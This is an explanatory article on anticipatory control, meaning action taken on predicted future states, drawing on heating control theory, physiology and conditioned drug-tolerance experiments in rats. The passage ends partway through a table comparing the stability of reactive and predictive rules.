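# Risks of anticipatory control in agents that act on predicted future states

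## What is anticipatory control, and why act before a problem appears?

Anticipatory control means choosing an action now because of a predicted future state. Reactive control responds to a deviation that has already occurred. Living bodies use both, as do heating systems, reservoir operators, stock managers and some AI agents. An agent that acts early can prevent harm that a reactive agent could only repair, but how well its action works depends on the quality of the prediction.

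For example, a house might be heated by hot-water pipes in a concrete floor. Heat from the boiler takes about two hours to reach the room after it enters the floor. After a mild evening, the outdoor temperature drops abruptly by 12 °C at midnight. In control theory, the house is the plant (the system under control), and the cold is a disturbance (an outside influence that pushes the plant off its target). The two hours are a delay, the time between an action and its observable effect.

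The house also responds slowly. Suppose its time constant is eight hours, meaning that the room goes about 63% of the way to its new temperature in that time. (These numbers are made up, but *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024), a field study of home heat pumps, gives several hours as typical for single-family houses.) If nobody adjusts the heating, the room loses half a degree in the first twenty minutes. At about that point an ordinary thermostat, which works by feedback, turns up the heating. The extra heat takes two hours to come through the floor, and by then the room is 3 °C too cold. A higher gain, which means a stronger action for the same deviation, can't prevent this drop, because heat from a boiler at full power takes as long to arrive as heat from a boiler at half power.

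A controller with a weather forecast can start the boiler at ten so that the heat arrives at the same time as the cold. To do this, it has to predict at least two hours ahead. Its horizon is how far ahead it predicts. It also needs a predictive model, which here is a formula that calculates future room temperatures from the weather forecast and the planned heating. Starting the boiler at ten is a preemptive action because it happens before the event it is meant to prevent.

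Now suppose that the cold front misses the town. Heat meant for a much colder night starts to reach the room at midnight. After twenty minutes the thermostat reads half a degree too high and shuts the boiler off, but the heat already in the floor keeps coming for another two hours. The room ends up 3 °C too warm, by the same calculation with the sign reversed.

### Rosen's definition

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and changes its state now "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant". *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation* (Poli, 2014) quotes this definition and describes a system, a model of it that runs faster than the system does, and a set of effectors through which the model's output can change the system. Someone, or natural selection, has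 divided the system's possible states into desirable and undesirable ones. The effectors do nothing as long as the model predicts desirable states. When it predicts an undesirable one, they act on the system, which may prevent it from reaching that state.

In anticipatory control, every cause still comes before its effect, because the controller acts on the output of an internal model and not on the future itself. Rosen (2012), in *Anticipatory Systems*, the second edition of a book drafted in 1979, acknowledged that scientists had routinely excluded anticipation from study because it seemed to let the future cause the present. But the boiler starts at ten because of a number already in the computer, which derived it from earlier weather readings and from what engineers know about the house. The computer finished well before midnight because the calculation takes less time than the night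 does. Deans (2021), in *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in organisms without brains, likewise argues that a prediction draws only on the past and present, and that it remains a prediction however inaccurate the model is. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, also finds no violation of causality.

Mistakes are good evidence for this reading. Judith Rosen, who wrote a preface to the second edition of her father's book, gives the example of flowers in her part of western New York. Native species begin to go dormant in the second half of August, in response to cues such as changing day length. Species from frost-free climates keep flowering until the first freeze kills them. If the coming frost itself acted on flowers, it ought to affect both groups. Growers can also fake the cues, which is how they get poinsettias to bloom in time for Christmas.

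Rosen would probably not have counted the heating controller as anticipatory. In *On Information and Complexity* (1985), he treated anticipatory control as a distinguishing feature of the living world and held that a system with one fixed set of states could not have it, which would exclude most of engineering. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, require among other things that the model preserve some property of the system that contains it. They class current AI systems, including large language models, as reactive. These restrictions may be a sensible way to mark off life, but they matter little for the risks of acting on predictions, because a controller with a wrong model does the wrong thing whether or not it is alive. The short definition covers both living and nonliving controllers.

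### Three ways of acting early

Many hot-water heating systems have an outdoor sensor and supply more heat as the air outside gets colder, without waiting for the rooms to cool. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) describes this as the traditional arrangement. Engineers call it feedforward, which means acting on an early sign of a disturbance before the disturbance takes effect.

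A standard example is the drum of a steam boiler, where the water level has to stay roughly constant. *Feedforward Design*, a chapter of a control textbook, explains why measuring the level alone can mislead a controller. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure in the drum falls and extra bubbles form, so the level rises at first even though water is leaving faster than before. A controller with only a level sensor would cut the water supply just when the boiler needs more. The remedy is to measure the steam flow as well and match the water supply to it.

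A pure feedforward controller lacks any reading of the result. It has no information about an open window, or about a correction that was too small. A simplified version of the formula in *Feedforward Design*, which leaves out timing, shows how much this matters. Let *g* be the share of the disturbance that feedforward cancels and *L* the strength of the feedback loop. The share that remains is

(1 − *g*) / (1 + *L*).

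With *g* = 0.8 and no feedback, 20% of the disturbance gets through. With *L* = 9 and no feedforward, 10% gets through. With both, 2% gets through. Engineers normally combine them because feedforward makes the difference between two terms small, so an error in *g* passes straight into the result, while feedback divides whatever is there by a large number.

A major advantage of this kind of feedforward is that it cannot make a stable plant unstable. Running the boiler does not change the weather, so the controller's actions do not affect the signal it responds to. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on process control, shows this algebraically because the feedforward term does not appear in the equation that determines stability.

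But an early signal may not be early enough. In the house with the heated floor, the outdoor sensor registers the cold at midnight, but the correction doesn't arrive until two. *Feedforward and Ratio Control* works through a case like this, in which the correction has a delay that the disturbance does not. The formula for a perfect correction then contains a negative delay, so the controller would have to respond before it received the signal. No physical device can do that, so designers settle for an approximation, though the controller could instead act on a forecast.

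Model predictive control is the standard engineering method for acting on a forecast that includes the agent's own actions. A heating controller uses its model to find the heating plan for the coming hours that gives the best result under the weather forecast. It carries out the first part of that plan, takes a new reading, and plans again with the horizon moved forward. The predicted room temperature therefore depends partly on the heating the controller has planned.

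It lacks the plant's actual response and relies on the model's estimate until the next reading. Some controllers carry out several steps of a plan before they measure again, to reduce sensing and computing. *Model Predictive Control*, a tutorial chapter, notes that such a controller runs without feedback correction between measurements. The error can also show up outside the room. In the heat pump study, if the sun and other outside sources supply less heat than forecast, the house needs more heating, and the heat pump draws more current than planned. That controller was meant to protect the house's electrical panel, so its designers built in a safety margin.

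Control engineers have learned about this dependence from failures. Bechhoefer recounts in *Control Theory for Physicists* that the successes of optimal control in the 1960s, especially in the space programme, led to overconfidence. The methods worked well in aerospace, where engineers can know the dynamics accurately, but poorly in paper mills and chemical plants, where they cannot. Many practical engineers went back to simple feedback.

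An agent can also treat a forecast as if the event had already occurred. For example, a thermostat whose input was the temperature predicted for 2 a.m., instead of the current room temperature, would respond to a predicted 17 °C exactly as it would to a measured 17 °C.

Milder versions are common. *A Sequential Modelling Approach for Indoor Temperature Prediction and Heating Control* (2020) gives a rule for warming a building by a set hour. The program predicts the warm-up time and starts the heating at once if that is longer than the time left. Otherwise, it can either fix a starting time, assuming that outdoor conditions will not change, or keep repeating the prediction as the hour approaches. Repeating the prediction lets it adjust the starting time if conditions do change. A buffer can make the start earlier. In their trial, the researchers withheld the real readings of ambient conditions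 from 14:40 to 18:00 and had one model forecast them. A second model then used those forecasts to predict the indoor temperature.

An agent that acts before a deviation occurs cannot observe it, so it has no way to tell a false alarm from a true one. A predicted room temperature reflects only the factors in the model, whereas a measured one also reflects those the model omits. Feedback control can tolerate a poor model because it uses a measured error, and an agent loses that protection when it calculates the error from the model's predictions.

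### Why not wait?

One reason to act before a problem appears is delay. *Feedforward and Ratio Control* notes that a feedback controller does not act until a deviation exists, so it can never hold a plant perfectly on target. If delays are long and disturbances are large and frequent, the plant may never settle.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* faces a version of the heated-floor problem. As it enters a host, it first meets warmth in the mouth and later a shortage of oxygen in the intestine. Switching to a metabolism that works without oxygen takes time and energy, and a badly timed switch can kill the cell. In an experiment that Deans describes, a rise in temperature alone turned down the genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up those for respiration without it, while oxygen was still plentiful. Larger organisms also prepare for predicted needs, a kind of regulation that physiologists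 call allostasis.

The strength of this reason depends on the equipment as much as on the plant. The heat pump in the panel study brought the indoor temperature to a new setting with a time constant of about seven minutes. A house with that heat pump has little need for a forecast if comfort is the only goal.

The other reason is that preventing a problem can take fewer resources than fixing it. In the steam boiler, too little water leaves the tubes without enough cooling and they may burn, while too much can send water into the turbine and damage it. Feedback would eventually restore the water level, but it would not repair the turbine. In heating, acting early can save energy. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* cites a field study in a residential building where predictive control used 26% to 49% less energy for heating and cooling than a simple on-off controller.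 Because the baseline was so simple, some of that saving may come from better control in general and not from prediction.

Whether prevention saves resources also depends on how many alarms are false. If a precaution uses one unit of resources and reliably prevents damage that would use ten, it is worthwhile only if more than one alarm in ten is true. Deans reaches a similar conclusion about evolution. Anticipation is useful where change is frequent, the response is slow and a present cue reliably precedes the change. It has no use in an environment that never changes, and in an erratic one some organisms do better by switching at random.

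Even where those conditions hold, anticipation can go wrong in four ways. The correction can be the wrong size. The controlled system can become unstable, so that a small deviation grows over time. (This can happen without prediction. Bechhoefer describes steam-engine governors that made the engine "hunt" for the right speed and sometimes run erratically.) Errors can compound when an agent feeds each prediction into the next. And the action can remove the evidence that would have shown whether the forecast was right. The owner of the heated floor can check an outdoor thermometer in the morning to see whether the cold came, but many agents that act on forecasts have no comparable way to check.

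## How does the body regulate itself by prediction, and what happens when it predicts wrongly?

Physiologists can teach an animal to expect a disturbance, then leave the disturbance out and measure the effects of the body's preparation alone. They can also cause the disturbance without its usual warning to see how much the animal had been relying on prediction.

In the traditional account, the body regulates itself through homeostasis, which means maintaining vital variables such as temperature, blood sugar and blood oxygen. The physiologist Walter Cannon defined it in 1929 and described it as a reaction. If blood oxygen drops, sensors detect the change, breathing speeds up and the oxygen level recovers.

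The rival account is allostasis, or regulation by preparing for predicted needs. Sterling and Eyer (1988) coined the word in *Allostasis* to mean stability through change. Peter Sterling, a neuroscientist, describes how the idea began in his chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (Schulkin, 2004). When he canvassed door to door in black neighbourhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s, many of the people who answered were partly paralysed by strokes. He never saw this when he canvassed in a rich white town in Massachusetts. Joseph Eyer, another biologist, had evidence that stroke, heart disease and high blood pressure accompany unemployment, migration and other social disruption. The two began looking for ways the brain could raise blood pressure.

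### Blood pressure and exertion

A person's muscles receive about 1.2 litres of blood a minute at rest and about 22 at peak effort. Blood pressure has to rise to deliver that much, but a reflex called the baroreflex slows the heart whenever the pressure goes up. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, use a game of dodgeball to explain the conflict. If a player's blood flow stayed at its resting level, the muscles would quickly tire. So the brain shifts the reflex's whole response curve, and a pressure that would normally slow the heart no longer does.

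In Sterling's account, the body first predicts how much oxygen it is about to need. Nerves then speed up the heart, narrow some blood vessels, widen others, and make the kidneys retain salt and water. Hormones reinforce these effects. Together, the nerves and hormones override the reflexes that resist these changes.

Sterling's main evidence is a recording of one man's blood pressure, taken every five minutes for 24 hours. The pressure stayed around 110/70 (the first number is the pressure during a heartbeat, the second the pressure between beats) for two hours, fell to 80/50 while he dozed in a lecture and jumped to 150/70 when someone jabbed him with a pin. It reached 170/90 during sex and fell as low as 55/30 for an hour of the night. Sterling points out that the pressure spent about as much time far below its most common level as above it. A badly tuned controller would have produced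 regular oscillations or a lag instead.

The recording shows that the body doesn't hold blood pressure at one value. It is weaker evidence of prediction, because the pressure rose after the pin, not before it. The rise may prepare the body for whatever usually follows a sharp pain, but a feedback controller whose target moved with the man's arousal could produce much the same trace.

Insulin is a clearer example. It makes muscle and fat cells take up sugar from the blood, and the sight, smell and taste of food trigger its release well before sugar from the meal reaches the blood. If the meal then doesn't come, blood sugar can fall too low, as Ramsay and Woods (2026) note in *Understanding negative feedback and classical conditioning of autonomic responses in physiological regulation*. Automated insulin delivery for people with diabetes has the same problem. Expectation can also raise blood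 sugar. Cannon found that members of the Harvard football team, waiting for a game, had so much sugar in their blood that it spilled into their urine.

### The efficiency argument and its critics

Sterling argues that relying on error correction wastes resources. If every organ had to meet sudden demands on its own, each would need a reserve, and the reserves would require a larger heart, larger lungs and more food. The body can instead temporarily divert blood from one organ to another. At peak effort, the kidneys' share of the heart's output drops from about 20% to 1%, as does the share going to the gut and its neighbouring organs. Diverted blood makes up about a tenth of what the muscles receive. The brain can't spare any, because a person faints within seconds of losing blood flow to it. How much the gut can spare depends on whether the person has just eaten, and how much the skin can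 spare depends on the weather, so something has to keep track of all the organs and set priorities.

In *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling adds that anticipation makes errors smaller and rarer. An animal that moves somewhere warm before it cools down saves the energy it would have needed to reheat itself.

The lending argument supports central coordination more directly than prediction. A brain that redirected blood as soon as the muscles ran short of it would also avoid duplicate reserves. Prediction adds a benefit if the shortage does harm or if redirecting blood takes time. A full account of efficiency would also have to include the energy animals spend preparing for demands that never arrive.

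Many physiologists thought the new word "allostasis" was unnecessary. *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) reviews their objections. Cannon chose the prefix "homeo", meaning similar, instead of "homo", meaning same, because he expected the regulated variables to move within a range. By the 1960s, other researchers had built models of temperature regulation with an adjustable set point, or target value. Carpenter argued in 2004 that allostasis was a vague cluster of ideas that had always been part of homeostasis, and complained that teachers had presented negative feedback as if it were the only kind of biological control.

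The critics are right about variation, but less clearly right about anticipation. Cannon never discussed whether an animal might learn to act before a disturbance, although he knew from Pavlov's work that digestive juices can flow before an animal eats. Ramsay and Woods think he would have accepted learned anticipation, which they see as only moving a correction to an earlier time. Berridge, a neuroscientist, holds that a response is not homeostatic unless a deviation triggered it. The dispute is mostly about the word "homeostatic", since both camps accept that animals learn to prepare. Ramsay and Woods also say that modern homeostatic theory predicts an error when an animal prepares for a disturbance that doesn't come.

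### Allostasis as a control problem

Sennesh and colleagues avoid some of this disagreement by separating two kinds of variable. Blood oxygen and blood sugar are resources that the body has to keep within a workable range. Blood pressure and heart rate are processes that change to keep those resources in that range. On this view, Sterling's recording is expected, because blood pressure varies to keep the oxygen supply steady.

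The body is then the plant and the brain is the controller, and each process has limits to what it can do. Sennesh and colleagues describe those limits with an S-shaped curve. For the baroreflex it is

*y* = *B* + *R* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *μ*))),

where *x* is the blood pressure, *y* is the activity of the reflex, *B* is its lowest value and *R* is the distance from its lowest value to its highest. The operating point *μ* is the pressure at which a small change gets the largest response. The gain *k* sets how steep the curve is.

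The slope of the curve at the operating point is *Rk*/4, and the band of pressures that takes the reflex from 5% to 95% of its range is about 5.9/*k* wide, so halving *k* halves the sensitivity and doubles the band. A steep curve works well if the brain has set *μ* close to the pressure that actually occurs. A shallower curve responds less but, as Sennesh and colleagues note, copes better with uncertainty. Before exertion, the brain moves *μ* based on a forecast. If the forecast is poor, the reflex is left on the flat part of its curve, where it can barely respond to changes in pressure.

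The brain can use signals from inside the body to tell how far the body is from its operating point, and its modelling of these signals is called interoception. The signals serve as feedback in two ways. The gap between the measured and predicted states is the prediction error, which can be used to correct the model. The gap between the measured and desired states is the control error, which can be used to correct the action. Either error can occur with little or none of the other. A dodgeball player who sees a ball coming but is too slow to dodge it has a large control error and hardly any prediction error, while one who catches a ball by luck has a prediction error but no control error.

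Sennesh and colleagues observe that carrying out a plan without feedback about the result amounts to assuming that the control error is zero. Their theory is a proposal about how the brain might work. S-shaped curves fit baroreflex measurements well, but that doesn't establish that the brain estimates such curves.

### Ethanol: preparing for a drug that does not come

Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers injected rats with ethanol every day, always after a distinctive cue. They took the rats' temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after each injection. It fell significantly on the first day, but the drop shrank from day to day and disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without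 ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose significantly above normal.

The animals had learned to warm themselves at the cue. When ethanol followed, this warming offset ethanol's cooling effect, so their temperature barely changed. When the cue came without ethanol, the warming raised their temperature. The learned response weakened over four sessions in which the cue came alone, and when the ethanol returned, the animals cooled again.

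Ramsay and Woods describe studies in which other researchers did the reverse and gave tolerant rats ethanol without the cue that normally came first. These rats cooled more than tolerant rats that received the cue, even though their feedback reflexes were available throughout.

The animals seem to have learned from the cooling itself. For *The importance of experience in the development of tolerance*, researchers injected mice with ethanol once a day. During the first five days, some of the mice stayed in chambers at about 36 °C, which offset the cooling, and others stayed at about 24 °C. On the sixth day, all the mice received ethanol at room temperature. The mice from the warm chambers had received the drug just as often but had never experienced the error in body temperature. They had not become tolerant, and they cooled significantly more than the others.

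An irrelevant event can also disrupt the learned response. *Attenuation of ethanol tolerance by a novel stimulus* describes rats so tolerant that ethanol no longer lowered their body temperature. When researchers switched on a bright strobe light after the injection, the rats' temperature dropped sharply. This is hard to explain if tolerance comes only from faster breakdown of ethanol, because a flashing light would not be expected to slow that breakdown.

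Keramati and Gutkin simulated the original experiment. At each cue, an agent either started a warming response or did nothing. Its reward was how much closer its temperature moved to the set point. Over repeated trials the agents learned to start the response, and they too overheated when the ethanol stopped. So the overshoot comes from a policy that was the best one available during training, and it does not require any fault in the learning.

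Whether such a policy is worth having depends on how often the cue is right and how harm grows with the deviation. Suppose, for illustration, that ethanol would cool the animal by 1.5 °C and that the response warms it by 1 °C. If the ethanol comes, the response reduces the deviation from 1.5 °C to 0.5 °C. If it doesn't come, the response creates a deviation of 1 °C. If harm is proportional to the deviation, the response helps on average when the cue is right more than half the time. If harm grows with the square of the deviation, the cue has to be right only more than a third of the time, because the response prevents twice as much harm when the cue is right as it causes when the cue is wrong.

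These effects also occur with drugs other than ethanol, and without any drug. Siegel (1977), in *Morphine tolerance acquisition as an associative process*, reports that rats became more sensitive to pain when they went through the usual morphine routine but received a placebo. Ramsay and Woods describe a study in which mice learned that one environment was at 21 °C and another at 4 °C. When the researchers put them in the normally cold environment but kept it at 21 °C, the mice still produced extra heat and their temperature rose.

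*Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance*, by Cunningham and Hallett, reports a result that fits the learning theory of tolerance less well. They gave rats one flavour before ethanol and another before a saline injection, 16 times each. The rats became tolerant and came to avoid the flavour that preceded ethanol, so they had clearly learned the connection, but the flavour made no difference to their tolerance. Ramsay and Woods explain failures of this kind by suggesting that a drug's first faint effects may act as the cue and outweigh any cue the experimenter adds. That may be right, but it also makes the learning theory harder to refute, because an experimenter can't easily give the drug without its first effects.

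### Heroin: a disturbance without its usual warning

In 1982 Siegel and colleagues published an experiment on overdose, which Ramsay and Woods summarize. Rats received escalating doses of heroin in one environment and injections of saline in a second environment that looked quite different. Control rats spent time in both environments but received no opioid before the test day, when every rat received a large dose of heroin. Half of the heroin-experienced rats received it where they had always had heroin, and the other half where they had only ever had saline.

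The death rate was 96.4% among control rats. Among rats with a history of heroin, it was 64.3% in the saline environment and 32.4% in the heroin environment. These last two groups had the same drug history, so the difference in environment alone roughly doubled the death rate.

Heroin kills by suppressing breathing. In Ramsay and Woods's explanation, surroundings the rats associated with the drug triggered a learned response that opposed this effect in advance. The rats also knew the saline environment, so the shock of a new place can't account for the difference. But they had learned that injections there were harmless, so that environment might have acted as a cue for "no drug" and suppressed whatever preparation they would otherwise have made.

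The ethanol animals prepared for a dose that never came, whereas rats given heroin in unfamiliar surroundings received a dose they had not prepared for. The first error left a rat too warm until it cooled down again, while the second could stop its breathing and kill it. Feedback was present in every group but did not prevent the deaths. Anyone who had watched the experienced rats only in their usual surroundings would have overestimated how much heroin they could survive elsewhere, because some of their tolerance depended on those surroundings.

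Siegel (2002) argues that research of this kind explains at least some overdose deaths among people who use drugs. The argument is plausible, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to take a dangerous dose in an unfamiliar room, so the evidence in humans is weaker than the evidence in rats.

### Nitrous oxide: overheating while the drug is still there

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, also cools rats at first. Kaiyala and Ramsay (2018), in *Concentration-related metabolic rate and behavioral thermoregulatory adaptations to serial administrations*, split 72 rats into six groups of 12. Each group breathed one concentration of the gas, from 0% to 75%, in twelve three-hour sessions. Implanted sensors recorded core temperature, and the researchers calculated heat production from the rats' oxygen consumption. The table compares the first 90 minutes of breathing the gas in the first and twelfth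 sessions and gives the change between them.

| Nitrous oxide | Change in core temperature | Change in heat production |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | +0.75 °C | +0.24 W |
| 60% | +1.47 °C | +0.50 W |
| 75% | +2.18 °C | +0.63 W |

The gas left the rats colder than the controls in the first session and warmer by the twelfth, so these figures include both the lost cooling and the new overheating, and are not degrees above normal. The rats produced more heat as the sessions went on. At one stage it matched the heat they were losing, so their temperature stayed normal and their regulation looked perfect, but heat production then kept rising.

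The researchers next put each rat in an alley that ran from 8 °C at one end to 38 °C at the other. Rats normally settled at about 25 °C, but while breathing the two highest concentrations they moved to about 20 °C. They still overheated for the first 90 minutes, producing extra heat even as they sought out the cold. Some of this heat probably came from running about, since rats on higher concentrations also moved more.

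The nitrous oxide rats' overheating may not be learned anticipation like the response to the ethanol cue. In both cases a warming response grows with repetition and ends in overheating, but the ethanol animals overheated when the drug was missing, while the nitrous oxide rats overheated as they breathed it. Ramsay and Woods argued in 2014 that a learned response can overshoot if the disturbance is smaller than expected or wears off sooner, but shouldn't if the disturbance is present at full strength. This makes sense because an animal that overheats every session has an error to learn from and ought to reduce its response.

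Attempts to extinguish the overheating failed too. In *Persistence of a hyperthermic sign-reversal during nitrous oxide inhalation despite cue-exposure treatment*, researchers gave rats 18 sessions of 60% nitrous oxide, then exposed them to the cues to try to extinguish the response. The overheating persisted whether or not the treatment included a cue for drug onset. By contrast, the response to the ethanol cue had weakened within four sessions.

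In a further comparison, researchers implanted 14 rats with pumps that released the opioid painkiller fentanyl continuously for days. The rats first became less sensitive to pain, then more sensitive than untreated controls, even though the pumps were still releasing the drug. The rats had no session to anticipate and the dose did not wane, so this looks like a slow adaptation that goes too far.

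Slower adaptation is the better explanation for the nitrous oxide result, but it isn't certain. Kaiyala and Ramsay suspect that stress hormones contribute. Their 2018 experiment also never tested rats that were used to the gas by giving them the usual cues without it, and learning is easy to miss without that test. Ramsay and Woods make this point about the mice in the cold environment. The learned heat and the reflex heat come from the same tissues, so a researcher who had only watched the response grow would probably have attributed all of it to feedback. For now, the nitrous oxide experiment is good evidence that a body can overcorrect persistently, but poor evidence about what happens when a prediction is false.

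### The cost of staying prepared

If the body prepares for something that never happens, ten minutes of preparation may do little harm, but years of it may do more. In *Stress and the individual. Mechanisms leading to disease* (1993), McEwen and Stellar introduced the term allostatic load for the cumulative physiological burden of repeated or prolonged adaptation to challenges that the individual finds particularly stressful.

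Preparing for a threat uses many of the same hormones and nerves as facing one. The response can end once the threat has passed. Sacco (2026), in *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation*, suggests that the response continues under chronic stress because the organism keeps mobilizing its resources without completing an action that would let it stop. Budaev, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *When prediction fails*, say that the load on the body may become harmful when an animal predicts challenges inaccurately, or when the challenges exceed its capacity or persist.

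Warning is not harmful in itself. Budaev and colleagues cite an experiment with European sea bass in which a visual cue came one minute before a stressor. Fish that had the warning released less of the stress hormone cortisol, so a short, accurate forecast seems to have reduced their stress.

The evidence that long preparation causes harm is less direct. Sterling cites studies in which monkeys had to keep their attention on a task. Their hormones shifted towards burning fuel, and when the demand went on for long enough their blood pressure stayed high. But the task also took effort, which itself strains the body. The effect of expectation is even harder to isolate in people, because those who expect trouble often live where there is a lot of it, and the trouble does harm too.

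Sterling saw allostasis as an efficient way to run a body and wanted it to replace homeostasis altogether, while McEwen concentrated on the damage that accumulates when the body's responses go on too long. According to Sacco, Sterling objected that allostatic load was too close to homeostatic thinking. Sterling also complained, in Schulkin's volume, that some writers had reduced allostasis to another name for the stress response. Day objected in 2005 that regulation burdens the body under any theory, so one could just as well speak of homeostatic load.

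In *Allostasis*, Sterling attributes high blood pressure with no obvious physical cause to a brain that chronically anticipates a need for higher pressure. In response, the kidneys retain salt, the vessels tighten and the appetite for salt grows. None of these parts is broken, and if a drug acts on one of them, the others will counteract it. Sterling would therefore rather change the prediction by reducing the demands on the patient and increasing the patient's sense of control. One of his examples is a diabetic girl who went to hospital 23 times in two years for emergency treatment. Beta-blockers did not help, but family therapy, in which her parents learned to argue with each other directly instead of through her, ended the relapses. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that the therapy worked by changing a prediction.

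McEwen's emphasis suggests that this approach has a limit, because a better forecast may come too late to repair vessels damaged by years of high pressure. The two views are compatible if the condition begins as a standing forecast and later becomes an injury. They also overlap on treatment. In *The concept of allostasis in biology and biomedicine*, McEwen and Wingfield describe a kind of overload that arises from social conflict while food is plentiful. This overload doesn't trigger an escape response, and they say only learning and changes in the social structure can counteract it.

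### From bodies to other agents

The ethanol and heroin experiments isolate the effect of a forecast on an agent that also has feedback, which is hard to do elsewhere. Their reasoning also applies outside biology, since the house with the heated floor overheated for the same reason as the animals that expected ethanol.

The numbers do not carry over to other agents in the same way. A death rate of 64.3% depends on the dose and on how rats breathe, and cannot be used to estimate how often some other agent will meet a disturbance without its cue. Physiologists also have to infer an animal's prediction from its response, so the nitrous oxide result is still open to argument. An engineer can often read a controller's forecast directly and compare it with what happened.

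An animal's overshoot may also reflect a sensible bias rather than a mistake. Budaev and colleagues suggest that natural selection favours exaggerated defences where too weak a defence could kill. Whether the same bias makes sense for a stock manager or a reservoir operator depends on how harmful overreacting and underreacting would be for them.

According to Ramsay and Woods, many physiologists now think that temperature regulation has no central controller. Separate loops, each with its own sensor and threshold, act on the same body, and the temperature settles where their effects balance. This could explain how a rat can heat itself and seek cold at the same time. A single planner that chose all its actions together would have little reason to do both, but separate controllers might. Goldstein, a stress researcher, compares this conflict to an overheated apartment in early spring with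 the furnace and the air conditioner both running.

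## When does acting on a forecast make a system unstable?

The rats that warmed themselves in anticipation of ethanol that never came were too hot for a while and then cooled down. In an unstable system, the deviation would keep growing until something broke or the equipment reached its limit. A wrong forecast can lead to either outcome, depending largely on what it predicts. If it concerns something the agent can't influence, such as the weather, the resulting error passes. A forecast that includes the effects of the agent's own earlier actions is riskier, because each wrong correction affects the next one.

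### When a wrong forecast only adds an error

A plant is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone. In a linear plant, a mistaken action adds its own effect to what the plant would have done anyway. If the plant is stable, that effect dies away once the action stops. So an outdoor sensor with absurd settings could make the house with the heated floor far too hot, but the error couldn't amplify itself.

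Feedforward can still do more harm than good, and Devasia (2002), in *Should Model-Based Inverse Inputs Be Used as Feedforward Under Plant Uncertainty?*, derives how wrong the model has to be for that. Suppose the plant should move by *r*. According to the model, each unit of action moves it by *G*₀, so the feedforward action is *r*/*G*₀. Each unit really moves it by *G*, so the plant moves by *rG*/*G*₀ and misses by *r*(*G*₀ − *G*)/*G*₀. Feedback then divides this miss by 1 + *L*, where *L* is again the strength of the feedback loop. Without feedforward, feedback has to deal with the whole of *r* and leaves *r*/(1 + *L*). Dividing one error by the other gives

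(error with feedforward) / (error without it) = |*G*₀ − *G*| / |*G*₀|.

Feedforward therefore helps if the model's relative error is below 100%. This condition does not depend on *L*, so it is the same for any feedback controller that keeps the loop stable. If the plant responds 1.5 times as strongly as the model predicts, feedforward halves the error. At twice the predicted response it makes no difference, and at 2.5 times it makes the error 50% larger. Feedforward still helps when the response is weaker than predicted, provided it is in the right direction, because even a tenth of the predicted response leaves slightly less error for feedback to correct. *Feedforward control under the presence of uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2004) derives the same 100% limit for feedforward against disturbances.

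Devasia points out that for most plants the model error exceeds this 100% limit at some frequencies, usually high ones. A model of a flexible robot arm, for example, might predict slow movements well but fast vibrations hardly at all. Devasia proposes using the model only at the frequencies where it is accurate enough and leaving the rest to feedback. A plant with several inputs and outputs needs a more accurate model. Feedforward is sure to help there only if the model error is below 100% divided by the plant's condition number, which measures how much more strongly the plant responds to some combinations of inputs than to others. If the condition number is 10, an error below 10% is safe, but with a larger error feedforward can worsen performance under some feedback controllers.

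The guarantee against instability no longer holds if the outdoor sensor is where warm air escapes from the house, because the heating then affects the reading and the feedforward becomes feedback. The guarantee also requires the plant to be linear, or close to it. A boat that rights itself after a small push may capsize after a large one, and a wrong forecast can cause a large push.

### When the forecast includes the agent's own actions

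Consider a water tank at the end of a long channel. Once an hour a controller reads the level and orders more or less inflow than usual. The changed flow takes an hour to reach the tank and then alters the level over the following hour. Let *x*(*t*) be the height of the water above its target at hour *t*, in centimetres, and *u*(*t*) the change ordered at that hour. Then

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *b*·*u*(*t*−1),

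where *b* is how far the level really moves for each centimetre ordered.

The reactive rule is *u*(*t*) = −*k*·*x*(*t*), with gain *k*. Substituting it into the plant gives *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *kb*·*x*(*t*−1). If the level is multiplied by some number *z* every hour, *z* must satisfy the characteristic equation, *z*² − *z* + *kb* = 0. Deviations die away, and the system is stable, if both solutions for *z* are smaller than 1 in size. (If the solutions are complex, the level oscillates.) For any equation *z*² + *pz* + *q* = 0, this requires |*q*| < 1 and |*p*| < 1 + *q*, so the reactive rule is stable when *kb* lies between 0 and 1. At exactly 1, the level oscillates indefinitely in a six-hour cycle, because the controller keeps ordering corrections for a deviation that an earlier order, still in the channel, is about to remove.

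An obvious improvement is to count that order. Suppose the controller's model has *b* = 1. The level an hour from now should then be *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*−1), and the predictive rule acts on that figure:

*u*(*t*) = −*k*·[*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*−1)].

This is the simplest case of a formula in Leonid Mirkin's course notes, *Time Delays in Control Systems* (2024). Mirkin remarks that prediction "is often viewed as an incautious business", but he derives the formula without using forecasting as a guiding idea. The orders still on their way are part of the plant's present state, and the controller has a record of them because it issued them.

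If the model is right, the rule multiplies the deviation by 1 − *k* every hour, starting when the first order arrives. The system is stable for *k* between 0 and 2, and with *k* = 1 the first order removes the deviation. The reactive rule is much slower. At its best gain of 1/4, the deviation eventually shrinks by about half each hour.

If the model is wrong, the characteristic equation becomes

*z*² − (1 − *k*)*z* + *k*(*b* − 1) = 0.

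The same test now gives three conditions: *b* must be positive, *k*|*b* − 1| must be below 1, and *kb* must be above 2(*k* − 1). The table gives the values of *b* for which each rule is stable.

| Gain *k* | Reactive rule | Predictive rule |
|---|---|---|
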